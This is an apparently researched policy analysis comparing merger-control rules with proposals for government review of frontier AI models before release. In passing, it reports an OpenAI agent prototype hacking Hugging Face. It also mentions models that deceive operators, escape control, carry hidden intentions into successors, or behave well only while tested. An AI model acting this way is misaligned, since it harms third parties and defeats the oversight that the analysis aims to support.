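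In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, including their compute. Whether a provider has to notify now depends largely on its own estimate of that compute.

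## The United States: voluntary review of AI models before release, and bills to make it mandatory

No federal law in the United States requires developers to tell the government about a large AI model. Since June 2026 the government has asked developers, under an executive order, to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Developers are free to refuse, and the order carries no penalty. In practice, the government seems to have more influence over releases than the order gives it. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make review mandatory.

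### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed the order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", after withdrawing an earlier version. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the withdrawal to concerns that the earlier version could make the United States less competitive in AI. The May draft included a 90-day review, which the signed order cut to 30 days. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, a news report on the signing, describes this as apparently the biggest change between the two versions.

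The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to set up a test and a procedure. The test is a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

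Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before everyone else. In return, the government is supposed to protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.

The American benchmark covers only cyber skills, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. But because it measures what a model can do, it would still cover a model with dangerous cyber skills that was trained with too little compute to reach the EU's threshold.

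Because the threshold is classified, developers cannot check for themselves whether a model meets it and have to ask the NSA. In the EU, the GRAIL judgment requires that merging companies be able to check a filing threshold themselves. But secrecy also keeps developers from training a model to score just below the limit, the way some companies priced their mergers just below the filing threshold. While the scheme is voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong breaks no law. If Congress attached a penalty, developers would need a quick answer that the government could not later take back.

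### How the 30 days compare with a merger filing

The HSR Act's first waiting period for mergers is also 30 days, but companies cannot close the deal during it. The agencies can extend the period with a second request, and companies that close early risk a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The June order asks developers for at most 30 days of access. Officials cannot extend that period, and developers may offer less time or no access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

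The 30 days are also counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described the window simply as the period before a model's broader release. If a developer gives a model to officials on 1 September, to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government has two months before the public can use it, but outside companies are already using it during the second month.

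Law firms nevertheless told their clients to take the order seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the 30 days, and warned that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that this was the first time the administration had directly addressed how frontier models are evaluated before release.

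### Is the government already blocking releases?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has described something much stronger than a voluntary scheme. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its proposal for federal legislation, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

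These claims are hard to check. ARI gives no examples, and neither the government nor the developers seem to have published a list of models that officials held back, or the reasons. ARI wants stricter regulation, and so do the journalists, judging by their comments on the bills. "Preventing" could also cover anything from an official forbidding a release to a company agreeing to a request for two more weeks of testing. Most large developers want government contracts and goodwill, so they might well agree to a delay that officials had no power to order.

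Officials may therefore have delayed some releases, but the public evidence does not show how many, for how long or on what grounds. This lack of information is a weakness of the arrangement. To block a merger, the European Commission must show the companies its evidence, and American agencies must persuade a judge. But a developer that agrees to wait after a phone call has no decision to appeal, and its competitors cannot tell whether officials would treat them the same way.

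A binding law might limit officials as well as developers. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was seriously flawed because it would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it was at the time. But any law that lists the grounds for blocking a release, and lets the developer challenge the decision in court, will restrict officials who until then relied on informal pressure.

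The White House has meanwhile expanded its role. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, although Congress had passed no law requiring such audits.

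### Voluntary merger filing in Britain and Australia

Merger control offers some evidence on whether voluntary filing can work, because Britain still uses it and Australia has just given it up.

British companies may complete a merger without telling the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but the CMA looks for deals that might harm competition. It can generally open a case up to four months after a completed deal becomes public. During the investigation, it can order the buyer to keep the new business separate, and at the end it can make the buyer sell it. Many companies notify the CMA because they want to know its view before they pay.

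In May 2020 Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, for $315 million without waiting for the CMA's view. The CMA ordered it to keep Giphy separate and to report regularly on how it was doing so. In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that month, £50 million for deliberately leaving required information out of the reports and £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without permission.

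The fine was about a fifth of Giphy's price, a far larger share than Altice, Illumina or the American oil companies faced. Britain had no duty to notify mergers, so the CMA fined Meta for ignoring an order it issued after the purchase. The CMA also made Meta sell Giphy, and the picture agency Shutterstock bought it in 2023 for $53 million. Meta lost roughly $260 million on the resale, several times the fine, which is probably the better reason for other buyers to approach the CMA early.

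Britain makes filing mandatory where national security is at stake. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government before acquiring more than a quarter of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

Until the end of 2025, Australian companies could also choose whether to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of a merger. To stop a merger, the ACCC had to go to court. It argued for years that companies were abusing this freedom by not notifying it, notifying it late, supplying incomplete information or threatening to close the deal before the review was finished. The ACCC saw only about 300 mergers a year, well under half the total.

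Australia made merger notification compulsory on 1 January 2026. Under the main test, companies must notify a deal if their combined Australian turnover is at least A$200 million and either the target has Australian turnover of at least A$50 million or the deal is worth at least A$250 million worldwide. The deal-value threshold can cover the purchase of a valuable start-up with few sales, such as GRAIL, as long as the start-up does business in Australia. Companies must wait for the ACCC's approval, and a deal completed without it is void.

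Under the June order, officials can't freeze a release while they test the model or reverse it afterwards, the two powers that make the British system work. The order is closer to the Australian system before 2026, but weaker, because the ACCC could ask a court to stop a merger.

The ACCC's problem of missed mergers matters less for AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a new model from any of them makes the news on the day of its release, so the government is unlikely to miss one. But officials may not hear about a model that a developer uses only internally. Late or incomplete information, the ACCC's other complaint, would do as much damage in a 30-day test of an AI model as in a merger review.

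### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, is the obvious body to run a compulsory system. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before release, so it had experience of voluntary testing before the June order.

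Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, rather than CAISI, as responsible for the new scheme. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. This arrangement suits a test about hacking, but Congress would probably need an agency with a wider remit to cover other dangers.

Such an agency would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for compulsory testing, argues that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The proposal relied on a new industry of private assessors, but the institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier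 developers.

That seems right at the current scale. If each of the five released a major model every two months, there would be 30 reviews a year, fewer than the 41 second requests the antitrust agencies issued in fiscal 2025. But every model would need a thorough test, whereas those agencies can let more than nine in ten filings through without an investigation.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and its daily fine

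On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the first bills for compulsory testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The bill would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Developers of larger systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

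The bill does not make release depend on the test results, although its requirement to take part resembles a standstill. The department would test the system for dangers such as deceiving its operators or escaping their control, and give the developer a formal report. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release the system. The bill also sets no time limit for the tests and does not define when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. If the department kept asking for more material, the developer would not know when it could go ahead. Under the HSR Act, by contrast, companies can work out when the waiting period ends once they have answered the government's questions.

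The ban covers releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. A developer could therefore use the system internally before complying with the testing rules, but its duty to take part might begin as soon as it took steps to start training.

The daily fine is almost 19 times the HSR maximum. For the 94 days that XCL and EP Energy were in violation, each company would have owed $94 million instead of $4.86 million. Even so, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could break the rules for 600 days before a fine at the minimum rate reached 3% of its revenue, the EU AI Act's cap. If it released a model a month too early, it would owe $30 million, which it might accept to beat a competitor to market.

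The $1 million is a minimum, however, so a judge could impose more. It also applies to companies of any size, and the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system. A start-up that adapted a very large open-weight model and released the result without taking part would owe the same as the company that trained it. The antitrust agencies usually forgive a first accidental failure to file, but the bill includes no such exception.

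Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme to be temporary. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it, whereas the FTC adjusts the merger thresholds every year without a vote. A compute threshold that only Congress can change could easily become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

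As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

### Three newer bills

By early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Before release | Who tests | Status in early December 2026 |
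|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Proposed by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
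| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | Independent organisations | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December; not law |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to EU merger control, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the government intervened, much as the AI Act allows in Europe. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because evaluators would test every covered model before release and the government would then decide whether to block it.

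The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and set up a voluntary federal testing programme. About seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

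According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. Additional duties depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. Like turnover in merger control, spending is a useful second measure because it comes from a company's accounts, and a developer can't reduce it by dividing its training among subsidiaries. ARI would also combine the two measures, covering only developers that have used 10^26 FLOP on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

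In July Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's supporters, praised it for setting uniform standards in place of a different law in each state, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a full discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill's evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally as well as before release. This would close the gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July was using an internal prototype, according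 to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. No merger authority has comparable power over how fast a company may grow without mergers. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

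*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties but doesn't specify amounts. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the three bills would give the government, but not the penalties for developers who break the rules. A regulator that can block a release may have less need for large fines, but only if it learns about the model in time, so the fine for failing to report a model matters most.

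Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, companies would not face routine testing until the second half of 2028.

ARI's proposal describes an emergency power in more detail. A senior official could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. In American merger control the agencies must also go to a judge, but under ARI's proposal the government could halt the model before doing so.

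### California and New York

State laws require developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to wait for approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation (TechBriefly, *California Enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose. Its penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. Because both states cap the penalty per violation, a company that fails to publish a required document may owe no more than it would for a single day under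 the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. ARI counts three states with laws of this kind.

### The chances of a federal law

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Unlike the three bills above, it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A day later, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators thought none of the pending AI bills was advancing.

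Political interest has grown since then, and the December bills are stricter than anything Congress was considering in the summer. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, one month after Schiff announced the MONITOR Act. Supporters of that bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

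## How far the merger rules fit frontier AI

Most proposals for government approval of AI models borrow from the regulation of drugs, aircraft, nuclear power or banks, and few mention mergers. Merger control is less demanding than most of these. Officials let the great majority of deals through after a short wait. An American company does not have to prove that its merger is harmless, whereas a drug company must show that its product is safe and effective. The merger rules are therefore attractive for a fast-moving industry, but some depend on features of mergers that AI models do not share.

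### The event that triggers a filing

A merger normally closes once, on a date both companies know. An AI model has no equivalent date, because its developer trains it for months, uses it internally, gives it to selected customers, releases it to the public and then keeps updating it. A law could require the developer to file before any one of these steps.

Filing before training gives officials the longest warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would first require a notice before each frontier training run and later add a risk assessment. Eventually developers might need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches and some risky biological experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, includes approval before training as well as before release. The developer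 would have to describe the model and its training schedule, estimate how its capabilities will progress, and show that agreed security measures are in place. Acting this early matters partly because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

Before training, there is no model to test. Officials reviewing a merger also have to predict the future, but both companies already have customers, prices and internal documents. Officials reviewing an untrained model have only a plan and a forecast, and models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted. Plans can still be informative. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives the example of biological sequence data in a training set, which could be a sign to officials that the model may gain dangerous biological skills. Notice before training is therefore worth having, and the EU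 AI Act already requires it, but a standstill at that stage would mostly make developers wait while officials studied forecasts.

A waiting period before internal use would address harm that occurs before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets and never sells the model. They also imagine a developer using a model with hidden bad intentions to build its next models, which could inherit those intentions. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new AI rules but finds it fairly practical to require tests before a developer uses a model to build its successor. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed.

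The start of internal use would also be hard to define, because researchers work with a model throughout its training. A law would have to choose a recognisable step as the starting point, such as letting the model change the company's own software without supervision.

The release of a model is easier to date than any other step, so it is the most natural point for a standstill. But releases have become frequent. In 2024 Belfield assumed that only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. With a 30-day wait for each model, Google could have kept up that pace, because waiting periods can overlap, but every model would have come out a month later. Officials would have had two or three Google models under review at any time, and about a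 dozen models in total if five developers had released as often.

Most updates would not need a full review, just as most European mergers go through a simplified procedure. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology examined in June 2026, calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Such thresholds are hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers often create models by fine-tuning existing ones, combining them or adding other software to them. Requiring a filing for every minor change would make little sense, but a general definition of a "new model" could easily miss changes that turn out to matter.

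They propose regulating the company. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The developer could have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and disclose any decision likely to produce a substantial gain in capability, whether or not anyone called the result a new model.

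A developer might try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any such attempt would be obvious. They are more worried that the law would not cover a smaller company whose model was well behind the frontier but still dangerous, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

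Filing by company works well for regular reports but less well for a standstill, because a waiting period has to delay a specific step. Using a "substantial" gain in capability as the trigger would be too vague to justify fining a developer that did not wait, and would fall well short of the predictability required in the GRAIL case. EU merger thresholds measure the companies, but the duty to wait applies to a particular deal. An AI law could likewise use spending to decide which developers it covers, and make them wait before releasing a new model or a large upgrade, with "large" defined by the amount of further training compute.

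### Turnover and training compute

Developers estimate their own training compute, whereas turnover is audited. Belfield nevertheless gives a good reason to use compute: developers can estimate it in advance, but they often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a question before answering, though many people had expected its next frontier model to need far more training compute than the last. o1 did much better than other frontier models at subjects such as mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at those tasks, and it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Models of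 this kind do better with more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

Training has also become more efficient. *Certified Safe* notes that on a standard test of knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters.

Even counting the training compute is difficult. The European Commission has settled some questions, such as whether discarded synthetic data counts, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise others. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training? A large model might also discover a more efficient design that lets its developer train a new model below the threshold. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might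 need a filing in one state but not in another. Developers would be tempted to choose whichever answers kept them below the threshold.

Turnover can also be a poor measure, as it was for GRAIL, which had none. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail to achieve their purpose because lawmakers relied on something imperfect but easy to measure. A compute threshold will probably stop serving its purpose sooner than a turnover threshold, because training has become more efficient so quickly.

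The FTC can adjust its merger thresholds in line with national income, but no comparable index shows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, so lawmakers would have to choose how to update an AI threshold. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* distinguishes between a frontier that moves as the field advances and one defined by the level of risk. If lawmakers raise the compute threshold as models grow, the number of filings stays manageable, but regulators stop reviewing models as dangerous as those they reviewed a few years earlier. If lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged, it will gradually cover many more developers, including small ones.

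A law could require a filing when a model shows a dangerous ability, instead of using compute as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities. The American executive order of June 2026 partly avoids this problem because the government sets the cyber test, but officials can only test models that developers bring to them.

Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as the whole definition. *Certified Safe* uses it this way, though it lists the threshold's possible inadequacy among its scheme's five main challenges. A law would depend less on a number that the developer calculates for itself if it also counted the developer's spending and, like the AI Act, let officials designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

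### Finding out about unreported models

Large mergers and public releases of AI models are hard to hide, but people outside an AI company might not notice a training run or a model that only its staff use.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve. A company would struggle to sell an unapproved medicine because health insurers generally pay only for recognised products, so insurers in effect help enforce the law. A developer that uses its own model internally does not need such cooperation from anyone else.

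A large training run needs an enormous number of chips. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies providing computing power could notice a run that its developer had not reported. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised reports on chip use. In one method he describes, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The Future of Life Institute has proposed a government registry of large chip clusters, partly so that officials could check what developers report.

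The puzzles protect trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. But the largest developers also use vast numbers of chips to serve their customers, so finding a chip in use is weak evidence of training by itself. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to report it. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less justified if developers could train frontier models across many separate sites or with far less compute. Carpenter and Ezell write that strict rules in one country could push developers to another.

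Chip records can therefore show that a company was able to carry out a large training run, but usually not that it did, whereas its employees would know. The Institute for Security and Technology considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to turn into law, since American financial law already provides templates. It is concerned, however, that the blueprint protects people who report "severe risks" without defining them. A filing threshold would make reporting easier, because an engineer who isn't sure that a risk is severe may well know that a training run passed 10^26 operations and that the company never notified anyone.

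Officials could also work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes and as bank regulators do. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators follow hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. A handful of AI developers would need far fewer examiners. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the necessary expertise barely exists outside the AI companies, so the government would have to hire their former staff, at lower pay. Many examiners would then be judging a past or future employer unless the law required a gap between the two jobs.

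Regulators can enforce merger rules without stationing officials inside companies because the deals those rules cover eventually become public. They could enforce an AI standstill the same way if it applied only to public releases. To enforce a wait before training or internal use, they would need people inside the company or access to its records.

### Undoing a merger and recalling a model

The main reason for making companies wait was that completed mergers are hard to break up. This argument is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. *Certified Safe* compares recalling a model this way to the FAA's grounding of Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024. It argues that a regulator with the power to recall products in practice also controls their release, presumably because few companies would launch a product they expected to have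 to withdraw.

But a recall only prevents further harm. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold in the United States in 1937 that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, but by the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died. Similarly, a criminal could use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers or plan a biological attack before the developer switched the model off.

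An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that such harms call for testing before release because they could be irreversible and largely impossible to compensate. Most of the damage from harmful mergers, by contrast, is financial, although the deaths of dialysis patients after local clinic takeovers are an exception.

Publishing a model's weights is harder to undo than a merger, because officials can order a merged company to sell assets, but a developer cannot recall published weights. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the developer also cannot observe what goes wrong when others use them. The case for a standstill is therefore stronger for published weights than for most mergers.

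A draft statute by Ball defines publishing a model's weights and providing access through the developer's servers as separate "distribution modes". Lawmakers could use this distinction to set a longer waiting period for publishing weights. The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. That is logical, but hard to enforce when thousands of people can download the same weights and modify them at home.

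Developers of open models could reasonably complain that a longer wait puts them at a disadvantage, even though their models help researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own. But a review would delay them by some weeks, while officials can do very little about a serious danger they find after a model is published.

The EU's rules on public takeover bids let a buyer acquire shares during the review but not vote them. A similar compromise for AI would let a developer offer a model on its own servers, with close monitoring, while officials decided whether it could publish the weights. Officials would also learn how people used the model. This arrangement would not protect anyone from harm done through the hosted version, so a model with clearly dangerous abilities would still need a review before any release.

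### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will wait for clearance if

probability of detection × fine > gain from going early.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $5 million, about 9% of its average daily revenue, for each day it released a model early. Skipping a 30-day wait would gain it $150 million. At the HSR Act's maximum penalty of $53,088 a day, it would owe $1.6 million, or about 1% of the gain, so the penalty would not deter it even if officials were certain to find out. To match the gain, the daily penalty would have to be about 94 times as high, or 188 times if officials caught only half of all violations. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day would offset only a fifth of the gain.

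Fines based on turnover work better in this example. The maximum fine would be $600 million under the AI Act, at 3% of turnover, and $2 billion under merger law, at 10%.

| Days early | Gain | Maximum HSR penalty | Detection needed with a 3% fine | Detection needed with a 10% fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $150 million | $1.6 million | Over 25% | Over 7.5% |
| 90 | $450 million | $4.8 million | Over 75% | Over 22.5% |
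| 180 | $900 million | $9.6 million | Fine too small | Over 45% |

A percentage fine does not grow with the length of the violation, so it deters long violations less well. The developer's gain would equal the maximum 3% fine after 120 days and the maximum 10% fine after 400 days. A daily penalty grows with the length of the violation, but at the American rate it would always be smaller than the gain.

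The chance of detection depends on what the developer does. If it releases a model to the public without waiting, officials are almost certain to notice, and either percentage fine would outweigh a month's gain. For secret internal use, the chance might be one in twenty. The expected fine would then be $100 million at the 10% rate, equal to the gain from 20 days, and $30 million at the 3% rate, equal to the gain from six days. The law should therefore penalise concealment much more heavily than an open release a few days early.

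These are maximum fines, and authorities usually impose much less. Each of Altice's fines was below 3% of the legal limit. If an AI authority imposed 3% of its limit, the developer would pay $18 million under the AI Act's limit or $60 million under the merger limit, and would profit from the early release in both cases.

The assumed $5 million a day could also be far too low. A month's lead might win large customers who stay for years. A start-up with revenue of $100 million might raise billions from investors because of a new model, while a fine of 10% of revenue would be only $10 million.

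The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that fines have become "little more than a budget line" for them. It attributes the FDA's power to its control over access to the market. An AI authority could similarly order a developer to take an unreviewed model offline until the review was finished. This would immediately end the developer's gain from the violation, and officials would not have to estimate it. Belfield suggests the harsher sanction of denying developers that break the rules the chips they need for frontier training. Companies would take this sanction seriously, but it could also stop a lot of lawful research because of a single late filing.

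### The legal test and the people who apply it

American merger officials ask whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. The phrase is vague, but courts have interpreted it since 1914, and economists have methods for estimating how a merger will affect prices. Officials reviewing an AI model would need a similar question and a reliable way to answer it.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a power of veto based on the results. They set out the conditions that make it work for medicines and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

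| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | Usually a molecule | Models that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Known companies | Companies that sponsor a drug are easy to identify | Few developers now, but cheaper training could add many |
| Tests that measure the risk | Large trials that look for known harms, such as liver damage | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined, and tests that can mislead |
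| Visible development and testing | Companies register drugs under study with the FDA | Developers share limited and inconsistent information |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies help | Computing providers may help, but developers abroad may escape the rules |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. Researchers in a drug trial can count how many patients suffer liver damage, but nobody can run a large trial of how often an AI model causes a catastrophe. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in a test and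 differently afterwards.

Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would list safety requirements during training, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and which safeguards the developer had to maintain. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it is hard to write a complete enough list or design reliable experiments, and that a developer might falsify the results. These problems are serious because the whole decision depends on the list and the experiments.

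Merger officials rely much less on experiments. They question customers and read documents that managers wrote for their own purposes. An AI authority could likewise require the developer's internal forecasts, test results and warnings from staff. These would show what the company knew, but not dangers that nobody there had noticed. A developer that altered the documents would risk exposure, as happened to KKR.

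OpenAI's blueprint is closer to merger control than to the regulation of medicines. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time limit set by law. But it could only recommend changes, and if it ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. A European merger also goes ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint's deadline rule would offer the least protection when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

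An extension seems better for AI than automatic clearance, which is tolerable for mergers because most are harmless and mistakes usually do limited harm. But without a final date, an understaffed office could block any release by not finishing its work. American drug law offers a precedent for a longer limit. In 1938 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new medicine, and in 1962 it extended the limit to 180 days.

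The Institute for Security and Technology reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. It expects CAISI's main difficulty to be the cost of experts and secure facilities for classified work, since the computing needed to test models is comparatively cheap.

Developers would also need a way to challenge a refusal. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of American law, concludes that Congress must authorize such rules and that an approval system may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure. Merging companies have that protection, but AI developers under informal pressure from officials do not. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model.

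Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. When Congress first regulated medicines in 1906, officials could generally act only after a product was on sale. As testing methods improved, Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Merger control developed in a similar order, with a ban on harmful mergers in 1914 and compulsory filing in 1976. Officials could learn what to test for in AI through lighter rules, such as registration and reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think gathering information is arguably the main task of regulation for now.

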